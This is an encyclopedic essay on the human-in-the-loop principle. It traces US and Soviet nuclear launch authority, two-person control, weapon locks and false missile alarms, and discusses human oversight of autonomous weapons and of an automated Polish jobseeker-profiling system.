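# The human-in-the-loop principle in nuclear command, autonomous weapons and AI policy

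## What "human in the loop" means and what it is meant to secure

The human-in-the-loop principle is the rule that a person, not a machine, must make certain grave decisions. It is most firmly established in the control of nuclear weapons, where the United States and several other nuclear powers have declared it as policy. Versions of it also appear in the rules for weapons that can pick their own targets, in civilian law on automated decisions and, more recently, in the safeguards around AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The wording and the human's role vary from field to field.

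An American missile crew consists of two officers who turn keys once they have verified a launch order, and no missile leaves its silo until officers like these have acted. On a warship that carries the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for shooting down incoming missiles, the gun can find a target and fire at it unaided while an operator watches. In a Polish job centre in the years after 2014, a computer assigned each unemployed person a category, which a clerk then accepted or refused. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the system by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, that category determined what help in finding work the person could apply for. All three systems involve a human, but they differ in whether the machine needs that person to act before it proceeds, and in whether the person could realistically say no.

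### The control loop

The word "loop" comes from engineering, where a control system senses, decides, acts, and then senses again to detect what changed. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on and takes another reading. Weapons can run the same cycle. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes the US Navy's description of the Phalanx, a gun that performs six functions by itself: search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and kill assessment. Searching, detecting and tracking are sensing, evaluating is deciding, engaging is acting, and kill assessment is sensing again to establish whether the target is still flying.

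The usual definitions describe a person's place in this cycle. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person has chosen or approved the action. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time. *Losing Humanity*, which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons in much this way. The scheme it used grew out of older research on automation, and some have criticized it.

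In practice the labels can be hard to apply. The C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx that the US Army first deployed at bases in Iraq in 2005, fires at incoming rockets and mortar shells. An Army publication described a human operator certifying the target, which puts the operator in the loop. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, described the operator of the same weapon as having only a veto and half a second to use it, which barely puts the operator on the loop. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision is too limited to matter. By contrast, the Pentagon's official term "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons under human supervision as well as those without it, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out in a review of the department's policy.

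Whether a weapon has a human in the loop also depends on which part of its operation is being described. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for British defence projects, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds a target on the aircraft's radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the intercept. There is a human in the loop for the launch but not for the final approach. Saying that a weapon has a human in the loop therefore tells readers little unless the speaker specifies which action has to wait for a person.

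### Informing, deciding and executing

For a nuclear launch, specifying which action a human controls means separating three kinds of work. Some people inform the decision by operating the radars and satellites, judging whether a signal is an attack, and laying out the options. One person makes the decision, and in the United States that is the President. Others execute it by passing on the order and turning the keys. A machine could take over any one of these jobs while people kept the other two.

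Official promises of human control often cover only part of the process of using nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the government to keeping a person in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". This wording covers informing and executing, and presumes that the President makes the decision. Other texts are narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Read literally, that would permit software to run the whole warning system. The US Congress, in its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, instead addressed execution, calling for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the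 President".

Informing is probably the easiest of the three to overlook. If a President has a few minutes to decide and orders retaliation because a computer has assessed that an attack is under way, the President has formally made the decision. How much human judgment went into it depends on whether anyone checked the basis for the assessment. The American pledge of 2022 covers this stage, but how fully depends on which actions count as "critical". The Arms Control Association notes that states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI tools in nuclear operations.

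### Always and never

Nuclear command has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when the President orders their use, since deterrence rests on an adversary's belief that they will, and they must never go off otherwise. *Always/Never*, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, which engineered many of the American safeguards, takes its title from these requirements. "Never" there covers accident, equipment failure, human mistake and malicious intent. The political scientist Scott Sagan credited his colleague Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma" in a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan thought political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible".

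Most safeguards against wrongful use can also prevent a valid order from being carried out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single officer would launch wrongly one time in a thousand and fail to launch on a valid order one time in a hundred. If two officers must act together and their failures are independent, the chance of a wrongful launch falls to one in a million, but the chance that a valid order is not carried out rises to about two in a hundred. Planners can recover some of the lost reliability by keeping spare crews, but each spare crew that can launch adds another chance of a wrongful launch.

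The historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *The President and the Bomb* (2016) how American practice first favoured "always" and then "never". President Eisenhower gave several commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in case Soviet tanks crossed into Western Europe and there was no time to call Washington. The Kennedy administration then required permissive action links, which are locks inside the weapons that prevent arming until someone enters the right code. Before the locks were introduced, people sometimes had to improvise. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, relates that in late 1960 a senior member of the Los Alamos laboratory advised an American soldier in West Germany to shoot at the nuclear bombs on German aircraft if he ever feared that someone was about to misuse them.

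Requiring a human decision stops a faulty circuit from starting a war by itself, but it also makes carrying out a valid order depend on people who may be dead, out of reach or unwilling.

### Five purposes of a required human decision

People have defended the requirement for at least five reasons: authority, error checking, restraint, responsibility, and respect for the person whom the decision affects. Each requires something quite different of the human, and a rule designed for one may do little for the others.

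Authority concerns who decides, so a rule secures it if only the entitled person can start the action, whether or not that person decides well. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman forbade any further atomic attack without his express permission. Wellerstein thinks the idea that the bomb was a political weapon, which only an elected civilian should control, began in this period. He argues that the American system is meant to guarantee that the President and nobody else can authorise nuclear war, and he finds nothing in it that would restrain a President who wished to do so.

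To catch a machine's errors, a person must be able to find out something the machine has missed. South Korea installed SGR-1 sentry guns along its border with the North for testing in 2010. Their heat and motion sensors can detect a person two miles away in daylight, but can't show whether that person is attacking or surrendering. The robot therefore sends a warning to a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person before deciding whether to fire. This gives the soldiers their own source of information and some time to use it. A C-RAM operator with half a second has almost no time to check anything, and Human Rights Watch links that situation to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong.

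Restraint here means the reluctance that may hold someone back from doing a terrible thing in person, even with full authority and correct information, together with the time that deliberation takes. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed an extreme way to secure it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1981. Surgeons would implant the launch code beside the heart of a volunteer, who would accompany the President and carry a butcher knife. To reach the code, the President would first have to kill the volunteer by hand. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon objected that the President might then never push the button, which would violate the "always" requirement. The press still retells the proposal, for example in Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice*, and Neatorama (2015) reprints it with the Pentagon reply.

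Restraint is also a large part of the case against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argues that someone who can identify with another human being will be more reluctant to harm him, and that a dictator with robot soldiers does not have to fear that his troops will turn on him. Defenders of such weapons answer that soldiers also kill civilians out of fear and anger, which robots do not feel. Human Rights Watch replies that emotions do not always lead to irrational killing, which is true but leaves open how often human feeling saves lives in war and how often it leads to deaths.

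Keeping a human in the loop is meant to ensure that someone is responsible for the outcome. If a robot chooses a target and attacks it unlawfully, the blame could fall on the commander who deployed it, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot. Human Rights Watch objects that holding any of the first three liable for what the robot did on its own would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody can punish a robot. A rule that a person must approve each attack settles in advance who is responsible. British policy, as quoted on the defence training card, treats human control of weapons as a guarantee of "accountability for weapons usage". But the rule can put the blame on an operator who had no practical chance of changing the result.

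Respect for the person affected is the purpose most remote from nuclear command. On this view, someone who faces a serious decision about their life should be able to put their case to another person and hear reasons, even if the computer would have reached the same answer. The Polish system offered very little of this. It used 24 pieces of data to sort jobseekers into three categories, and those in the lowest, around 30 per cent of the unemployed, could expect little help. The law gave them no right to learn how the computer had reached the result, to challenge it or to demand human intervention. Profiling supposedly required consent, but Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that people who refused lost their status as unemployed.

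There was still a human in this loop, since the clerk could refuse the computer's result. Early statistics suggest that clerks did so in just under 1 case in 100. Confidence in the tool is unlikely to explain why they agreed so often, since 44 per cent of local job centres told a government evaluation that the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch's explanation is that most staff lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

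The case of Harold Hering shows that a launch procedure can secure authority without providing error checking or restraint. In 1973 Hering, a major in the US Air Force, asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. The Air Force dismissed him. Wellerstein explains the dismissal in terms of deterrence, because an adversary may doubt that the missiles would ever be launched once officers start to question orders. Hering's procedures let him confirm that an order was authentic, which is all that authority requires, but not whether the President had misread a warning or lost his mind, and they gave no one further down the chain the task of finding out. The President alone was responsible for error checking and restraint in the decision to use the weapons.

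Bruce Blair, who had served on a missile crew, thought this intolerable. His *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) called the combination of the President's unfettered authority and an unstable nuclear posture a "compound existential risk". In an earlier interview, Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, he said the system lacked a check on the President because the people who built it worried that the military might use the weapons without civilian approval, and assumed that whoever was in charge would be sane. Congress was then discussing a remedy that would have added the secretary of defense and the attorney general to the chain of command for any first use of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein points out that if a second person's consent were required, the two might disagree or one might be unavailable, which would make the deterrent less credible. This objection is strongest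 when missiles are already on their way, and weaker against a rule confined to first use, because there would usually be time to find the second person.

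## Presidential authority, two-person control and locked weapons, 1945–1987

The President's sole authority over American nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. In the 1940s no computer had any part in ordering an attack, and the officials who wrote the first nuclear rules feared that generals might use the bomb too readily. By the 1960s their successors also feared that an officer might lose his mind or an ally might seize a weapon. The resulting rules determine which humans may act and how many must act together.

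### How the President came to decide alone

The first order to use atomic bombs left the pace of the attacks to the Army, so air commanders could have continued them without asking Washington again. General Thomas Handy, the Army's acting chief of staff, issued the order on 25 July 1945. It provided that after the first attack "additional bombs will be delivered on the above targets as soon as made ready" (OSTI, *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*).

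On 10 August 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, reported to the chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority" from the President, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023). Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids", as quoted in Wellerstein's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (2018).

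In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material. The President could direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary", as quoted from the act in the *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952), a National Security Council paper. Wellerstein (2025), in an excerpt from his book on Truman, points out that this left open who could order an attack. In practice, civilian custody did much to restrict use because the military did not have the bombs.

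In July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the whole nuclear stockpile to the military. He argued that divided control risked confusion and delay in a surprise Soviet attack, and that soldiers needed to handle the weapons before they had to use them. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the issue was whether civilians or the military should control the bomb. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman told the officers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wipes out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later, Truman told his cabinet that he had refused.

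Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, had meanwhile asked who could authorise the use of atomic weapons, suggesting the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President or some other agent of the government as possibilities. The National Security Council answered in NSC-30 that the Chief Executive would decide "when he considers such decision to be required". Truman tacitly approved the paper in September 1948, and Wellerstein regards it as the first official document to set out sole presidential authority. NSC-30 does not require the President to consult anyone and sets no criteria for the decision. The Council also declined to settle in advance whether the country would use the bomb at all, because it feared that any sign of doubt might encourage a Soviet attack. NSC-30 thus resolved a contest between civilians and soldiers but did not address the possibility that the President might make a mistake.

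Later presidents delegated some of this authority. Blair (2014) describes declassified documents in which successive presidents set conditions for senior and mid-grade generals and admirals to launch nuclear weapons themselves. Soviet leaders rejected such delegation and instead built an apparatus for automated retaliation.

### A Minuteman launch

The Minuteman, a missile kept in underground silos, entered service in 1962. Two officers in a buried launch control centre oversee ten missiles and can take over others if neighbouring centres fail. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch sequence at Delta One, a centre that is now a historic site. Wiese's Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, explains the reasons for several of the steps.

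1. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the loudspeaker. The officers verify that it is authentic.
2. They open a small red safe that holds the two launch keys. Each officer has secured it with a separate combination lock, so neither can open it alone.
3. They enable the missiles, which a code controller in Wiese's article compares to cocking a pistol. Until then the missiles ignore a launch command.
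4. The officers strap themselves into their chairs. The commander reads out the codes and the deputy repeats them.
5. Both turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
6. This sends a single "vote" to the missiles. A second vote has to come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.
7. Gas generators push open the 80-ton silo doors and the missiles leave.

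The crew's part takes less than five minutes, and the missiles need about another half hour to reach their targets.

The second vote prevents two officers who have both gone mad, or been bribed or threatened, from launching on their own. According to Wiese, if one centre tries to block an authorised launch, several others can override it, and if every crew underground were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio. An officer who refuses to turn a key therefore withholds one vote but probably does not stop a launch the President has ordered.

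### Two people for each task

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) requires two-person control throughout any operation with nuclear weapons, not only when keys are turned. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to detect a wrong step promptly. During maintenance, one technician may do all the work while the other watches, but a guard who does not understand the wiring cannot serve as the second person. The rule guards against both malice and mistakes. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the Air Force's aim that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

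Seals on the launch switch and the coded panels make violations harder to hide, because they break if anyone operates the switch or removes a panel. The officers examine these seals when one missile crew relieves another. They use a special viewer to check for counterfeit seals, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), an appendix to a history of the Minuteman.

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a literature review for Sandia National Laboratories, traces the practice to the protection of money and valuables and to firms' wish to limit their liability. The review begins with two robberies that defeated it. In 1983 a gang entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, having learned from an employee which two guards each knew part of the vault combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over the guards and threatened to kill them until they opened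 the vault, then left with three tons of gold. In 2004 another gang took the families of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast hostage, and the two men, who both had keys to the vault, helped the robbers steal £26.5 million. Two-person control kept a single dishonest employee from opening the vault alone, but it gave little protection when robbers could coerce both people at once.

Screening is meant to reduce the chance that either person is dishonest, unstable or easy to pressure. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the process starts with a security investigation and a medical evaluation. An official then reviews the candidate's personnel file, checks professional qualifications, interviews the candidate and decides whether to certify them. Certification can lapse at any time. According to the Minuteman appendix, a relative's death, bad debts or a medicine that causes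 drowsiness can take an officer off duty until the problem has passed, and members of the programme must report worrying behaviour in themselves and one another.

Wiese notes that the screening removes both people who might launch without an order and people less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force selects for obedience to a valid order as well as for stability, which matters for any argument that relies on the crews to stop a reckless president.

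The process has missed a good deal. *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recounts a 2014 Air Force investigation that found missile officers using cocaine and ecstasy. Investigators also found 34 officers cheating on their monthly certification exams, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92 officers. None of this shows that anyone came close to an unauthorised launch. But in a culture of cheating, both members of a crew may well cheat, and a second person gives much less protection against faults that both share.

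### Independent and shared error

If two people check the same work and each independently misses 10 per cent of the errors, an error will get past both of them 1 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.10).

Suppose that a false signal, perhaps from a faulty gauge that both checkers trust, misleads them both 5 per cent of the time. If each person's overall miss rate is still 10 per cent, each must miss about 5.3 per cent of the errors in the remaining cases, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. Both then miss the same error in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3 per cent, of cases, which is about five times as often as two independent checkers would. Adding three more people who read the same gauge would only reduce the figure to about 5 per cent, whereas five independent checkers would all miss only 1 error in 100,000.

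The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* uses the same figure of 1 in 100,000 to introduce a real case in which five checks failed. In 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a plane that was supposed to carry unarmed ones. The handlers in the storage area had an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew did not wait for the inspection to finish or look through the glass portholes that would have shown them the warheads. A driver called the missiles' identification numbers in to a control centre, where nobody checked them, and the navigator did not look at the wing with the live missiles. The plane flew to Louisiana and stood unguarded for nine hours before anyone noticed.

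The chapter attributes Minot to people relying on others and slacking off, and the airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. Although no single false signal explains Minot, the effect is much the same as with the faulty gauge, because each check becomes weaker for a reason that also weakens the others.

Engineers can design independent safeguards more directly than commanders can. Modern American warheads contain two barriers, called stronglinks, that keep electrical energy away from the firing system. If each fails in fewer than one in a thousand accidents, and the failures are independent, both fail in fewer than one in a million, which is the safety requirement. The stronglinks open to different signals, so that a flaw in one is less likely to defeat the other. One responds to the warhead's flight path, and the other needs a signal of human intent, which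 according to the Department of Defense a person must enter and the weapon cannot store. This requirement literally puts a human in the loop, and its purpose is to prevent lightning, fire or a stray current from setting off a bomb.

Requiring four officers in two launch centres to act together is a powerful safeguard against a rogue officer, because all four are unlikely to want to start a war at the same time. It does not protect against a President who orders a launch because of a false warning. All four officers receive the same order, and because it is authentic, every officer who checks it correctly will accept it. The EU's AI Act now includes a two-person check, which likewise protects better against one person's mistake than against false information given to both.

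### Locks, and the dispute over the zeros

Two-person control also does little if a whole unit is willing to misuse its weapons, or if an ally's soldiers seize them. In the early 1960s about 7,000 American nuclear weapons were with NATO commands, many under a token American guard. President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160) of 1962 ordered technical controls on them, whether American or allied forces had custody. These locks were meant to stop someone who already had a weapon from using it without authorization. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the administration presented the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, but that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, was more worried about Americans. He could imagine a local commander under pressure who felt sure that Washington would let him use the bomb if it knew how bad things were. In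 other accounts, the allies were the main concern.

The earliest permissive action links were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Later locks had longer codes, and some disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries. Engineers worried more about someone wiring around the lock than guessing the code, so from 1961 the Livermore laboratory worked on designs that would make the weapon useless if anyone tampered with it.

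The codes were difficult to manage. A technician who replaced a lock's power supply might learn its code, so the same code could not go into every weapon. Each small batch of weapons had its own code, so the command system had to translate one presidential order into many codes. By the 1970s, strategy required the President to be able to release some batches without releasing others.

A further problem was that the President might die before giving the order. In 1979 the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found ways to divide a secret so that only certain groups can recover it. *Nuclear Command and Control* illustrates the method with an imaginary British rule under which two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can arm a weapon if the Prime Minister is dead. The unlocking code is a point on a vertical axis. Each minister gets a different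 point on a random line through the code, and each general gets a point on a random plane that contains the line but not the axis. Two ministers can draw the line and see where it meets the axis. Three generals, or two generals and a minister, have the three points they need to reconstruct the plane, which meets the axis at the same place. One minister or two generals alone learn nothing useful. The method extends two-person control to any group a government specifies, but like the locks, it establishes only that enough of the right people have agreed.

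The locks spread slowly, partly because the American military resisted them. Commanders accepted them when they saw that they could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. In 1974, during a conflict that apparently involved Greece and Turkey, the defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs, and it took about two more years to fit them. As late as 1981, around half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks, and both old and new types of lock remained in use in 1987. Navy weapons at sea generally had no PALs. Launching a submarine's missiles instead required several keys and most of the crew.

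The Minuteman had a related device, a coded switch inside the missile rather than the warhead. Blair, who served on a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, alleged in a 2004 essay that the Air Force had set the switch's code to eight zeros because it cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

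Blair (2015) replied by citing a 1973 technical manual that has the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Its launch checklist has the crew turn the enable switch without first entering a code. A 1978 manual adds a step for inserting an unlock code. Between the two manuals, Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command in charge of the missiles, introduced a programme called Rivet Save to save money by using fewer crews and letting one officer sleep on duty. The command's official history for 1977 says this required "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centre, so that the crew would receive the code only with a launch order.

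The Air Force could perhaps defend its sentence by treating the zeros as a switch's resting position and not as a code, but that would not justify the broader impression that the lock had always worked as intended. The command's own history indicates that crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to enable their missiles, and that the presence of other officers prevented an unauthorised launch. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule. The Air Force introduced effective locks fifteen years after the missile, mainly so that it could relax a rule about personnel.

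### An authentic order from an unsound president

All of these safeguards apply to people below the President. An officer with heavy debts can lose access to a launch key, but the President undergoes no equivalent screening and needs no one else's agreement to order a launch.

Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training as a missile officer during the Watergate scandal, when Richard Nixon was president. He asked his instructor privately after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He later said in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* that he had assumed "some sort of checks and balances" kept one man from ordering an attack on a whim. Ron Rosenbaum, who traced Hering decades later for Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), thought the question had no good answer.

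Supporters of sole authority have a serious argument about time. Blair reports that American studies from the Cold War found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending orders. These findings strengthen Wellerstein's objection that a required second person might be unavailable. Letting a general veto the President's order would also violate the principle Truman defended against Forrestal, because it would give the armed forces a share in a decision that civilians had deliberately kept from them. Giving the veto to another civilian would avoid that problem, but that person might still be unavailable.

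The case of the Soviet submarine B-59 supports letting officers judge whether to fire. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the submarine to force it to the surface. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, which required the agreement of three senior officers. Vasily Arkhipov refused. He had heard the same explosions as the others, but because his task was more than confirming that an order had been given, he had a chance to catch an error that an American missile crew would have missed even if it followed its procedures perfectly. The submarine's situation is closer to a decision about first use than to a response to an attack already on its way, since the charges turned out to be harmless and waiting put the crew at little risk.

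Kurtz (2024), in the Air Force journal article *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, defends the present arrangement on different grounds. He argues that the public can count on the integrity of the armed forces, while critics picture an unstable president ordering a nuclear strike and a powerless, intimidated military doing nothing. Some senior officers might well refuse an unlawful order, but this is a prediction about their character, and procedures lower in the chain of command work against refusal. The Air Force screens out officers who seem unlikely to turn their keys, gives other crews the means to override those who refuse, and dismissed Hering after he asked his question.

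## Keeping the launch decision from computers, 1960s–1991

When American officials gave the President sole authority over nuclear weapons, they did not need to specify that a human had to make the decision. By 1960 American computers were searching radar data for signs of a Soviet attack, and long-range missiles had cut the time to respond to minutes. Planners began to consider launch on warning, a policy of firing the country's missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The President might still give the order, but would have to rely on a computer's evidence and decide in whatever time remained. Some critics concluded that presidential authority was passing to machines.

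*Launch On Warning*, an article in Science for the People, a magazine run by activist scientists, described a system that the Defense Department had been considering for over a decade and that would leave the launch decision "entirely to machines". But it added that the version most often considered gave the President, or someone acting for him, a choice of yes or no. That version has a human in the loop by the usual definition. People still disagree about how much human approval means when the person giving it has a few minutes to decide and little to go on except a computer's assessment.

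### The time budget for launching under attack

A missile fired from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), satellites could detect the heat of its engine within seconds, and computers could process the data within minutes. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could pick up the missile about 15 minutes into its flight. American procedures called for this second detection because two independent systems are unlikely to produce the same false alarm at once.

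Officers assessed a warning in up to three conferences. The Missile Display Conference was fairly routine. The Threat Assessment Conference was more serious and brought together the top duty officers of the main command posts. Only the Missile Attack Conference brought in the President, and Borning reported that nobody had ever convened one.

If the officers waited for the radars, 15 of the 30 minutes would be gone. A missile crew needed up to five more to carry out an order, and the duty officers might confer for three, as they did during a false alert in June 1980. That left roughly seven minutes to reach the President, brief him, get his decision and send his order to the crews early enough for the missiles to clear their silos. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

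If the President acted on satellite data alone, he would have several more minutes but no independent confirmation. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive sooner and might leave him no usable time.

The deadline was partly a choice. It applied to missiles in silos, because planners in both countries feared that increasingly accurate enemy warheads could destroy them. Submarines at sea did not face that threat, so a government could ride out an attack and retaliate once it knew the attack was real. But the same attack might kill the leaders or cut their links to the submarines.

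### Who caught the false alarms

On 5 October 1960 the warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should behave. On 9 November 1979 a computer running a test tape of a simulated attack was mistakenly connected to the live warning system. Ten fighter aircraft took off during the resulting six-minute alert.

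Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more, and later a launch of land-based missiles. A chip had failed in a computer that relayed warnings from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the lines, the computer constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The failed chip replaced the zeros with random digits, and the messages carried none of the standard codes for detecting such errors. About 100 bomber crews were ordered to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The duty officers called off the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds because NORAD itself had no sign of an attack, the command posts were receiving different information, and the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern.

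On 26 September 1983, a computer system warned Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, of American missiles. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* says the warning was based on data rated at the highest reliability. Petrov judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors, and no missiles arrived.

Borning worried a lot about accidental war, but he thought the United States had been nowhere near launching in 1979 or 1980. He credited human judgment and procedures that allowed enough time to notice a faulty computer. This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors, but in the American alerts, the officers who caught them could compare screens and telephone one another. A President would receive their conclusion and have no sensors of his own. He could judge whether an attack was politically plausible, which is a useful check in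 calm times, but in a crisis it would probably make a false warning more believable.

Events in November 1956 suggest that a crisis can badly distort judgment even when no computer is involved. One night, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports, including that unidentified jets were flying over Turkey and that a Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fleet was on a scheduled exercise, and the other two reports also had harmless explanations. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the coincidence might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Borning expected that officers in a similar crisis would be slower to dismiss a warning as a computer error. He also saw the military relying more on software to combine reports,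 which would leave people less time to check the results.

The few minutes the President has to decide do even less to encourage restraint, because under launch on warning, each minute he deliberates makes it more likely that the missiles will be destroyed in their silos. Requiring his order still keeps authority over the launch with him, but it adds only a little error checking, mostly at times when a false alarm is least dangerous.

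### Perimeter

The Soviet Union had less time than the United States to react to an attack, because American missiles in Western Europe could reach it sooner. Partly in response, it built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system for ordering retaliation after the leadership had died. Perimeter entered service in 1985. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former American arms control officials, mentions it as an early example of combining automation with nuclear weapons.

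Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, and from Westerners who interviewed him and his colleagues after the Cold War, including Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman. Their accounts agree on the main steps.

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system. At other times it cannot order a launch.
2. Sensors look for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
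3. The system tests its links to the leadership and the General Staff. If they still work, the decision stays with the people at the other end.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. As these fly across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

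People therefore still had to activate the system and give the final order from the bunker. They had a smaller role in carrying out that order than in the American system, because the signal could reportedly launch missiles without any action by the launch crews.

Yarynich and Hoffman also describe a fully automatic version, in which a computer would have ordered the retaliation with nobody in the bunker. They say Soviet officials considered this design and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet weapons designer, told American interviewers much the same in the 1990s. The evidence is testimony that insiders gave years later, and a published order or design document would be stronger. Still, the Soviet government was apparently willing to automate much of the process but not to remove the last few officers.

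The officers' value as a check is harder to judge. Cut off from everyone and with explosions overhead, they would have known little more than the sensors had already registered, and it is unclear how free they would have felt to do nothing. But Perimeter waited for actual explosions, so a false alarm caused by the moon or a faulty chip could not by itself have met the conditions for a launch. Yarynich thought Perimeter also made the Soviet Union safer because a leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. If Yarynich was right, automation further down the chain gave the leader more time to hold back. Present-day advocates of automated retaliation can also use this argument.

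### WarGames and Johnson v. Weinberger

The 1983 film *WarGames* introduced the American public to the issue. It opens with a drill in which a missile officer, who believes the order is real, refuses to turn his key until he can speak to someone. An engineer then urges visiting presidential advisers to "take the men out of the loop", while the general in command at NORAD argues for keeping them. Civilian officials side with the engineer because the crews might not launch, a failure that the real Air Force tried to prevent through screening and overrides. The computer that replaces the crews at the launch controls nearly starts a war because it does not distinguish a game from reality. The film gave a mass audience a phrase that engineers already used, but later officials did not necessarily take their wording from it.

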